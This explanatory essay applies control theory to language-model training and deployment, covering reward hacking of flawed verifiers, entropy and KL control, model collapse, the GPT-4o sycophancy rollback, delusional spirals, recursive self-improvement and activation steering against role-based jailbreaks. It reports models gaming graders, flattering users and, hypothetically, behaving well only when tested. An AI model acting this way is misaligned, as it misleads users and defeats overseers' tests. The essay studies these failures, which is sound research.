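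Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, followed the process during training. A small language model had to replace a row of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of its answer. Each question included a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that failed the check. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct.

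In simpler simulations, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were hacks at the start. At 10%, correctness rose along with the score. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Under the equation for A and B, the dividing line would be 50%, because the rarer answer becomes rarer still. In these simulations, a smaller share of hacks is enough to start the runaway because answers share parameters, so strengthening correct answers can also strengthen hacks.

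Some flawed graders do little harm. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used a task in which a program can compute the true score exactly. The model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that settled the decision. They trained it for 150 steps with several graders:

- One grader checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so naming extra ones cost nothing. The model began to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features where three mattered. The grader's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.
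- A grader that checked only the decision itself soon accepted everything, and 137 of the 150 steps taught the model nothing.
- A language model acting as judge did no harm.

Training with the exact score reached 0.871 on average. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the kind of failure beforehand by testing each grader on pairs of answers with known true scores, much like calibrating a sensor before connecting it to a controller. The grader that led to padding preferred the worse answer 21% of the time. The size of the damage was harder to predict and varied between repeated experiments.

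### Holding variety at a target

Loss of variety is easier to control than hacking, because the training system can compute variety from the model's own probabilities. The usual measure is entropy, H, which is the average of −ln q over the tokens the model writes, where q is the probability it gave each one. A model that always writes the same thing has an entropy of zero.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance R rose as entropy fell, along the curve

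R = b − a·e^H,

where a and b are constants for a given model and data. Across eleven models, Cui and colleagues saw 73% of the entropy disappear in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, which also brought 76% of the eventual gain. On this curve, a model whose entropy has reached zero can't improve beyond b − a.

Entropy falls when tokens that are already likely receive above-average scores, much as A pulled ahead of B. A small fraction of tokens causes most of the fall. Neither rewarding entropy directly nor applying a KL penalty to every token was effective, so Cui and colleagues restricted the updates for those few tokens. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), which accompanies their code, the better of their two methods raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter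 one.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the other method, Clip-Cov, slows the loss of entropy but doesn't hold it at a target. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that making the model's choices more random while it writes likewise postpones the collapse without preventing it, just as friction only delays the fall of the ball on the hilltop.

*EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) holds entropy at a target with proportional and integral correction. Learning from successful answers lowers entropy and learning from failed ones raises it, so the controller multiplies the weight of successful answers by 1 + u and that of failed ones by 1 − u. Here u is the current error (entropy minus target) plus a hundredth of the sum of past errors. The controller changes the weights only for tokens with a probability above 95%. If entropy is 0.05 and the target is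 0.1, u starts at −0.05. After 100 steps with the same shortfall, u reaches −0.10, and the controller multiplies the weights of successful answers by 0.90 and those of failed ones by 1.10.

When the model learned from its own current answers, proportional correction was enough. When the answers came from an older copy, it left a lasting error, and only the integral part removed it. Yang and colleagues compared the results with GRPO, which let entropy decay. The figures are averages over six mathematics tests:

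| Method | Current answers | Answers from an older copy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.2% | 49.3% |
| Proportional correction only | not reported | 52.2% |
| Proportional and integral correction | 58.7% | 54.7% |

The designer still has to choose the target by hand, and entropy is only loosely related to performance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the relation depends heavily on the task. This weakens the case that Cui and colleagues' curve is a general law. In one run described in *What Broke & Why*, entropy stayed high without Clip-Cov, but accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

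### Identical readings

A controller can hold the variable it measures perfectly while the variable that matters drifts. Suppose a model starts out giving correct answers half the time and hacks the other half, and the grader accepts both. One training run moves it to 80% correct answers, and another moves it to 80% hacks. For simplicity, all correct answers count as one answer and all hacks as another.

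| Reading | 80% correct, 20% hacks | 20% correct, 80% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 100% | 100% |
| KL from the start | 0.19 nats | 0.19 nats |
| Entropy | 0.50 nats | 0.50 nats |

Moya and colleagues used this symmetry to prove that no controller relying on the training record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. This holds even if the controller uses every answer, score, probability and gradient in the record. If the accepted answers were relabelled so that each hack counted as correct and each correct answer as a hack, the record would stay the same, so the controller would make the same update. An update that makes hacks rarer under one labelling therefore makes correct answers rarer under the other. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, just as more readings from the same sensor don't reveal an unstable mode that the sensor can't detect.

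The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a method may still succeed if it relies on a correct assumption about what good answers look like. Ackermann and colleagues assume that true quality changes gradually between similar answers, so a sharp peak in the measured reward is probably an error. They penalise steep gradients to discourage training from settling on such peaks. This did better than a KL penalty in several tasks and stopped a model from exploiting a language-model judge. But they don't show that it avoids broad regions where the grader is wrong, and in one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, hacks increased despite a gradient penalty.

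### What a distance limit guarantees

A defender of the KL limit can reply that it doesn't need to detect hacks. If the starting model rarely hacks and the trained model stays close to it, hacks must remain fairly rare, and people have more time to notice them.

The mathematics supports this for short distances. If a hack has probability q at the start, a limit of K nats lets it rise at most to the probability h for which

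h·ln(h/q) + (1 − h)·ln((1 − h)/(1 − q)) = K.

| KL limit in nats | Hack that starts at 10% | Hack that starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.5% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 95% | 18% |
| 8 | 100% | 63% |

A limit of 0.1 nats gives substantial protection against a rare hack, but it also restricts useful learning. A model that starts with a 40% pass rate can reach at most 62%. At 8 nats, the target in Ziegler and colleagues' example, the limit guarantees almost nothing. The limit also bounds only how often hacks occur, so a rare hack may still do serious damage.

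These are worst cases that training may never approach, so a limit can be useful in practice even where it guarantees little. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded runs that ended more than 20 nats from the starting model, because larger distances had tended to coincide with repetitive reward hacking.

The limit does give people more time, but a model held at a fixed distance can't move further in a good direction either. The extra time helps only if someone uses it to gather information that the grader lacks. When Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons during training and retrained the reward model on them, people preferred the resulting summaries of online posts 71% of the time. For simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a cheerful style, the new comparisons made no difference.

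Moya and colleagues tested a more direct use of new information. They audited some of the accepted answers by checking whether each was really correct. They then adjusted the updates to make the hacks they found less likely, without slowing the rise in accepted answers. On the digit task, this raised the share of correct answers from 2.2% to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

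In theory, the audits correct the share of hacks proportionally, so some hacks may remain. The proof requires the audits to be accurate and to cover every hack the model might produce, although the experiment succeeded with less coverage. A program can check every answer perfectly when the answers are rows of digits, but developers often use an imperfect grader because a reliable check is slow or expensive.

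## Can the loops that run through data and users be damped?

In the experiments on flawed graders, the questions and the grader stayed the same while the model changed. Once people act on a model's output, the model also changes the data its developers collect for the next version. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's records then seem to confirm the prediction. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and work out when repeated retraining converges.

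### When retraining settles

Suppose that μ percent of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted default adds ε points of actual default. A bank that refits its model to last year's results changes its prediction θ by the rule

θ → μ + εθ.

With μ = 4 and ε = 0.5, a bank that starts by predicting no defaults observes default rates of 4%, then 6%, 7% and 7.5%, which approach 8%. The prediction settles at μ/(1 − ε), by the same sum as for the sound system, or 40% with ε = 0.9. With ε = 1.1, the default rate rises from 4% to 8.4% to 13.2% and keeps climbing until every borrower defaults.

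A settled prediction can be accurate and still do harm. When the bank's predicted default rate settles at 8%, half of the defaults happen only because of the bank's prices, but the bank sees no error to correct because its prediction matches the outcome.

For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the furthest that the data can move when the parameters change by 1.
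- γ is the smallest curvature of the loss.
- β is the most that the gradient of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by 1.

If the parameters change by 1, the data move by at most ε, and this changes the gradient by at most εβ. The best-fitting parameters then move by at most εβ/γ, which is an upper limit on the loop gain. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, which gives the bank's condition that ε must be below 1.

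*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the loss has no curvature, and retraining flips between −1 and 1 however weakly the data respond to the model. Neural networks generally don't meet the curvature condition either, so the theorem doesn't cover language models.

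The settled model also isn't the one with the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin that lands heads more often when the model gives heads a higher probability. With a bias towards heads of μ = 0.1 and a feedback strength of ε = 0.3, the settled model predicts heads 64% of the time, and the coin lands heads at that rate. If a model predicts 75% instead, the coin lands heads only 67.5% of the time. That model still has a smaller squared error, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable. A developer who minimises error this way has a reason to make people more predictable.

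### Old data, penalties and random exposure

Retraining can also overcorrect. Suppose that for each extra minute of delay a traffic app predicts on a road, enough drivers avoid the road to cut the actual delay by 1.5 minutes. Then ε = −1.5, and retraining on only the latest data makes the predictions swing more widely each round. If the app trains on equal parts of the last two rounds of data, the swings shrink by about 13% a round. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves more generally that using data from earlier rounds lets retraining converge for a wider class of problems.

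Old data act as friction here, so they slow the runaway for the bank with ε = 1.1 but don't stop it. Training on the last two rounds reduces the growth of its error from 10% to about 7% a round. To stop the runaway, the bank needs a restoring force, such as a penalty on large predictions. Adding 0.5·θ² to the squared error makes the prediction settle at 10%. Actual defaults are then 15%, so a lasting error remains.

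A recommender system can lower its loop gain by choosing some items at random. Suppose that two songs are equally good, and that one song's lead in this week's plays becomes 1.1 times as large in next week's recommendations. If the platform picks a tenth of its recommendations at random, the factor falls to 0.99 and the lead slowly disappears, but the random picks aren't matched to the listener's taste. Updating the recommender half as often, without random picks, would only make the lead grow half as fast.

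Users can also apply a correction. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, proposes that listeners coordinate their behaviour to steer a music platform towards emerging artists when they can't change its model directly.

### Models trained on model output

Language models affect their successors' data more directly, because developers train new models on text from the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for AI detectors' errors. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 over the two years before. It was lowest, at 11.6%, on the most central sites in the web's network of links.

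Suppose each generation of a model is a normal distribution fitted to 100 samples from the previous generation. The samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is on average 1% too small. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

A standard adjustment, dividing by 99 instead of 100, removes this bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. In a typical run, the variance still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations, while a few runs with large variances keep the average up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance converges to zero even with the adjustment. The mean drifts too, because nothing corrects it and the loop gain is exactly 1, so each generation copies the last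 one's error in full and adds a new one.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the time this collapse takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per generation. For a simple model of word frequencies, they prove that a word that occurs 100 times in the original text has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations.

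Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each new generation on the output of the one before. Later generations wrote more of the text the first model was most likely to produce, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation continued by describing something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

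### Keeping the original data

In these experiments, most or all of the original data disappeared after the first generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data on the web accumulate instead. They trained language models with up to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The loss rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier data.

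They also proved the difference for linear regression. If each generation uses only the latest output, the average squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If all data accumulate, batch n makes up only one nth of the total, so its sampling error shifts the model by only one nth as much. In units of the first model's error, the total is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. A larger data set alone isn't enough to achieve this. If each generation trains on just as much data, but all of it from the latest model, the error keeps growing, though only logarithmically.

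Accumulated data resemble friction that gets heavier over time, since past errors stay in the model while new ones count for less. The original data supply a steady restoring pull only if they keep a fixed share of the weight. With a share of 10%, only 90% of any deviation from the original data passes to the next generation, so the loop gain is 0.9. The table applies this to the same regression problem:

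| Generation | Latest output only | 10% original, 90% latest output | All data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.3 | 1.6 |

The friction works so well here because sampling errors point in random directions. If every generation adds the same bias b, the total grows without limit under accumulation, while the fixed share limits it to 9b. However, the accumulated bias is only 4.2b after 100 generations and takes about 12,000 generations to pass 9b, so friction may be enough in practice. A consistent bias might also explain why Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models got slightly worse even with accumulation, and stopped drawing details such as glasses.

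### How much human data is enough?

Accumulation is less reliable when a model exaggerates what it has learned. Developers often sample text at a temperature T below 1, which makes likely outputs even more likely. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, describe the resulting loop as

θ' = τ(θ) − θ + r(θ₀ − θ) + training error.

Here θ is the list of probabilities of the possible outputs, τ(θ) is that list after the temperature adjustment, θ₀ is the human distribution, and r is the ratio of new human data to new synthetic data. The term r(θ₀ − θ) pulls θ back toward θ₀.

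If there are just two outputs and people use them equally often, a small imbalance x follows

x' = (1/T − 1 − r)x.

This is the equation x' = (a − k)x, where the growth rate a is 1/T − 1 and the correction strength k is r. At T = 0.5, the imbalance shrinks only if developers add more human than synthetic data. At T = 0.8, it shrinks only if they add more than one part human data to four parts synthetic. With no new human data and T = 0.5, the imbalance doubles each time the data set doubles, even though the original data are still in it. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, accumulation kept the loss from rising even at T = 0.3, but they trained only a few generations of models.

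Marchi and colleagues prove that a much higher ratio of human to synthetic data is sufficient for any number of outputs. At T = 1, this ratio is at least 2n² for n possible outputs. For two outputs, that is eight to one, although the equation shows that any amount of human data works. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it is 5 billion to one. The ratio is a safe upper bound on what is needed rather than a practical minimum.

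Part of the dispute over model collapse is about what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with image models, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, which in control terms means the loop was stable but had a lasting error. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

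The same distinction reconciles more recent results. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Entity Ranking under Iterative Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2026) cites work showing that accumulation can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds that a fixed share of synthetic data leaves an error that more data can't remove. That error doesn't run away, however, and a two-stage training schedule eliminates it.

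A model's average score can also stay stable while it gets worse at some skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on accumulated synthetic data and tested it on mathematics problems. The model improved at skills it was already good at and got worse at weak ones. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise consider the loss of rare material a real threat, but think catastrophic collapse is avoidable. The evidence supports them, provided that developers keep their old data and continue to find human text. Human text is getting harder to find, however. Visokay and colleagues could correct for detector errors because they needed only an average, but a filter for human text has to judge each page correctly.

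### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback can enter training as a reward as well as through text. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

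Several checks failed to stop the release. The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. Such trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, neither will detect the problem.

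OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and changed its standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday, three days after completing the release, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked like a hard trip, because OpenAI could return to the earlier model without knowing which change had caused the problem.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early testing phase, and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be a better signal, but it takes longer to measure, and users can remain satisfied with a model that misleads them.

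### Chatbots and their users' beliefs

Restoring an old model doesn't restore what its users believed before. If a chatbot agrees with a mistaken belief, the user may state it more confidently, and the chatbot may agree again. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs perfectly rationally. Even these users could become confident in false beliefs, including when the chatbot couldn't invent facts and when users knew that it might be sycophantic. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) uses another mathematical model and finds that sycophancy amplifies a user's initial belief above a critical threshold, and that strong enough outside evidence can reverse this.

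Severe cases do occur. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Conversations tended to continue much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. But the researchers selected users who reported harm and whose logs showed delusions, so these figures can't show how common such spirals are or whether the chatbots caused them.

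Experiments on broader groups give mixed results. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people, in which interacting with a biased AI system increased people's biases more than interacting with other people did.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that everyday chatbot advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. In the study, 1,500 people made ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. They first reported which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. Their leanings converged even though the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Of 249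 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

A second version, instructed to be more sycophantic, raised that difference from 29 to 59 points. It brought people together less, but left them no further apart than people who decided alone. Participants also found it less useful, which suggests that demand for flattery has a limit. By contrast, *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a 2026 study in *Science* in which sycophantic answers increased users' trust and dependence.

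Conlon and Schwardmann measured one conversation per decision, which is one trip around the loop. The users in Moore and colleagues' study often exchanged thousands of messages. Both findings can hold if the loop gain is below 1 for most people and above 1 for a few, or if it rises as people come to rely on a chatbot and hear less from other people.

Longer experiments have begun to test this. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The effect in the paper's title would weaken the correction users get from other people. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) also followed users for three weeks and tracked how often they turned to the chatbot for answers to subjective personal questions.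 They did so significantly more over time with a sycophantic chatbot but not with a balanced one. However, a direct comparison found no difference between the trends (p = 0.99), so the study doesn't show that sycophancy caused the rise.

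## Can feedback control keep a language model's behaviour from drifting?

In those trials the chatbots stayed the same while their users changed. A model's own behaviour can also drift during a long conversation or through repeated retraining. The largest drift might come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system repeatedly modifies itself or builds its successor.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* that only feedback can keep a self-modifying AI aligned, meaning that its goals stay close to what its developers intended. He compares the traditional plan of giving the AI exactly the right values at the start to launching a rocket towards Mars and never steering it. A slight error in the launch angle would make the rocket miss by millions of kilometres. Real spacecraft correct their course on the way,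 so the launch angle needn't be perfect. Similarly, developers could start with a roughly aligned model and correct it after each round of self-modification.

Millidge adds that simple controllers often control complicated systems. A thermostat works without a theory of how heat moves through a house, so a weaker AI system might be able to control a stronger one. Delay should also matter less than it does for a rocket, because developers can pause the AI after each round until their tests finish.

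The argument has four requirements:

- The sensors, such as tests of behaviour and readings from inside the model, must reveal every kind of misalignment that might arise, and do so faster than the AI changes.
- The actuators, such as further training, must be able to correct each of these deviations. Millidge's minimum is that a dial marked "go left" never makes the system go right.
- The setpoint must be precise enough for a program to calculate how far the model is from it.
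- Developers need at least a rough idea of the dynamics, that is, how a round of self-modification tends to shift a model's values.

Millidge doesn't claim that anyone has all of these. He thinks the first will probably require significant advances in interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

### What readers objected to

One reader replied that nobody knows the physics of self-improvement, so nobody can specify the path that corrections should restore. Control theory supports this objection only in part, because the controller with k' = x² stabilises a process whatever its growth rate. But its designer still has to know which way the actuator pushes and that any hidden lags are short, and nobody has established facts like these for self-improving AI.

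Another reader warned that AI may change in jumps, with small modifications causing large differences once a system passes some threshold of ability. This is a serious problem for Millidge's argument that a controlled system stays near its resting point, where it is easy to control, and so remains controlled "almost by induction". The argument holds inside the region of attraction, but a single round can carry the system out of that region, and earlier successes with small deviations may not show where it ends.

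Pausing removes the delay between rounds, but deviations can still grow within a round. Suppose that corrections work only on deviations below 1, and that each round multiplies a deviation by 5. The developers must then bring it below 0.2 before every round, so their tests must detect a deviation of 0.2. If a later round multiplies deviations by 20, the limit falls to 0.05, and tests that detect nothing smaller than 0.2 are no longer sufficient.

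A third reader said that developers have no reliable way to measure how far a model is from the target, and that if they had one, they could simply train the model to reduce the distance and wouldn't need control theory. The first claim is right. The controller that held a model's KL at 8 nats, for example, regulated a distance that was a poor guide to quality. The second claim is weaker, because training a model to reduce a measured distance is itself a feedback loop, and developers would have to repeat it whenever the model changed again. The reader also noted that training exploits any error in the measurement, as it did with the flawed graders.

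The hardest objection for control theory concerns AI that resists correction. According to one reader, pessimists expect the first system to have the wrong goals already and to accept correction only while it is too weak to gain by refusing. They aren't worried about small deviations growing from round to round. Control theory can allow for the worst disturbance within a known bound, but it also assumes that a sensor's readings depend on the state in a fixed way. If a system behaves well whenever someone tests it, the readings are the same whether its goals are right or wrong. Millidge's plan doesn't address this case, because it starts with a model that is already well aligned and has the goal of staying so.

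### The case against closed loops

Gordon Worley draws a nearly opposite lesson in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*. An open-loop system carries out its plan whatever the results, while a closed-loop system observes the results and can use them to improve itself. Open-loop AI gets better only when people improve it, which gives them a chance to decide whether they should. Worley would restrict AI that can change its behaviour without a training process involving a human, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. He guesses that a moratorium would make people perhaps 20% safer, but doesn't explain how he got that number.

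Worley raises several objections himself. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together, and a language model with fixed weights can still adapt through its memory of a conversation. People who improve an open-loop AI are also part of a closed loop. One reader added that factories have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s. Engineers at these factories limit how far and how fast the controller can change each setting.

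Control theory supports Worley in one respect, because cutting a path through which growth feeds itself lowers the loop gain without needing a sensor. But you can tell little about a loop's danger from whether it is closed. A loop with a gain of 0.5 settles, while an unstable aircraft crashes when its control loop is opened. A human in the loop is also a controller with a delay, like the Gripen's pilot. The factories' limits on the size and speed of changes fit the theory better.

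### Does a conversation run away?

Researchers can study drift within a single conversation. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of thousands of numbers called activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used these activations to build a sensor of drift. They had three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer questions both as the ordinary assistant and in the roles of 275 characters. Subtracting the average activation for the characters from the average for the assistant gives a direction, the assistant axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how much it is acting as the assistant its developers trained.

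In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

The drift looks more like the result of a steady push from the user than a runaway, and the model seems to return to its normal range when the push stops. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. In one conversation, a user first got the model to play a broker of illegal stock tips, and later requests for ordinary explanations brought it back to its normal range. However, what a user writes next depends on the model's last answer, so the user and model together could still have a loop gain above 1. These conversations can't show whether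 they do, because another AI played the user.

If drift is mostly a steady push, simple corrections should greatly reduce it. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions. Some drifted substantially, and a single reminder of the intended role largely restored their usual manner. Compressing the earlier conversation didn't reliably do so. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) studied models that simulate people over long conversations. Repeating the full description of the person reduced drift, and using a monitor to time the repetition worked no better overall. According to the paper, a stable persona may still be a wrong one, since the correction preserves whatever description the researchers supplied.

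### Holding activations in a normal range

Lu and colleagues also used their sensor for control. They chose a minimum position τ, and at every token a program changes the activations h to

h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, nothing changes. If the position is 3, the program adds 2v, which brings it up to 5. The researchers call this activation capping, and they had to apply it in 8 to 16 neighbouring layers at once.

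The researchers tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) that relied on assigning the model a role. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these same tests to choose the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds, so the results may slightly overstate the benefit. Without capping, the jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so many would still succeed after a 60% cut.

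Capping resembles a thermostat, since it takes a reading at every token and acts only when the reading is too low. In replays of conversations where a model had encouraged a user's delusions or isolation, the capped model hedged its claims or suggested contact with other people. But the researchers kept the user's original messages, so the replays don't show whether capping would stop a spiral in which the user reacts to the new answers.

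### Countering a shift during training

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which serve as sensors for single traits such as sycophancy. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) describes how to compute one. The model writes one set of answers under an instruction to show the trait and another under an instruction to avoid it. The vector is the average activation over the first set minus the average over the second. Subtracting a multiple of this vector from the model's activations as it writes suppresses the trait.

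Developers can also use the vector to keep training from instilling a trait, a method called preventative steering. If new training data tend to make a model hallucinate, or invent facts, the developers add the hallucination vector to the activations throughout training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less towards it.

Preventative steering works as a counterweight rather than as feedback, because developers fix its strength in advance and it doesn't adjust as the trait grows. In a simple linear picture, if the data push the trait up by 10 units and the steering vector supplies 8, the model learns the other 2. If the data push it up by only 5, the model learns −3, and the trait ends up weaker than before training. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) found a similar effect when they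 used the method while training a model on harmless medical data. The model's sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their normal levels to about zero.

Chen and Arditi also taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 new facts. Ordinary training raised accuracy on those facts from 6% to 93%. Both ways of using the vector could bring hallucination back to its original level. With preventative steering, accuracy on the new facts reached 79% and general knowledge was largely unaffected. Subtracting the vector as the trained model wrote reduced accuracy to 37% and also harmed general knowledge.

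*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker suppression in three models, perhaps because the steering was applied to one layer instead of every layer. Without steering, training on data designed to teach each trait raised its score to at least 89%. Preventative steering at the highest strength tested left sycophancy at 28% to 76% and hallucination at 70% to 95%, depending on the model. General knowledge scores changed by at most about two percentage points.

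### Proportional, integral and derivative steering

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, applied Minorsky's three kinds of response to activations. They treat a model's successive layers as moments in time. The error r(k) at layer k is the average activation for prompts with the wanted property minus the average for prompts without it, and the correction is

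u(k) = K_p·r(k) + K_i·(r(0) + … + r(k − 1)) + K_d·(r(k) − r(k − 1)).

The constants K_p, K_i and K_d set the strengths of the proportional, integral and derivative parts. Common steering methods use only the proportional part. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the three parts do the same jobs here as in an industrial controller, except that the integral part removes only as much of the lasting error as steering can correct.

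They tested two models on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Correction | Gemma 2 2B: toxic answers | Gemma 2 2B: MMLU | Llama 3 8B: toxic answers | Llama 3 8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17% | 53.1% | 5.80% | 65.3% |
| Best proportional method of the same type | 0.68% | 51.8% | 1.21% | 64.2% |
| All three parts | 0.51% | 51.3% | 0.72% | 64.5% |

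Proportional correction accounts for most of the improvement. The further gain in the last row is no larger than the typical variation between runs.

Despite the method's name, feedback takes place only while the researchers are designing the corrections. A program calculates the corrections beforehand from the two sets of prompts, then applies the same ones to every conversation. They don't get stronger if a conversation pushes the model unusually hard.

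### Do the sensors cover the ways a model can go wrong?

Each of these sensors measures a direction that somebody chose to look for. If a growing fault does not affect any of the measured directions, the model is not detectable in the control-theory sense.

Lu and colleagues found that a role's position on the assistant axis explained only about 15% to 27% of the variation in how often a model answered harmful questions. For example, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers.

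Persona vectors can cover more, but only traits that a model will display on request. Zeng and colleagues tried 53 traits in two models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any answers when the instruction contained the word "evil", so the usual method produced no vector. A vector from a retrained version of the model worked on the original. Safety training that stops a model from showing a fault can also make that fault harder to measure.

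Nine of the traits, including resourcefulness and opportunism, concerned work as an autonomous agent. Both models already showed all nine strongly, and steering barely strengthened them. Zeng and colleagues only tried to strengthen traits, so their results don't show whether a developer could steer a model away from opportunism.

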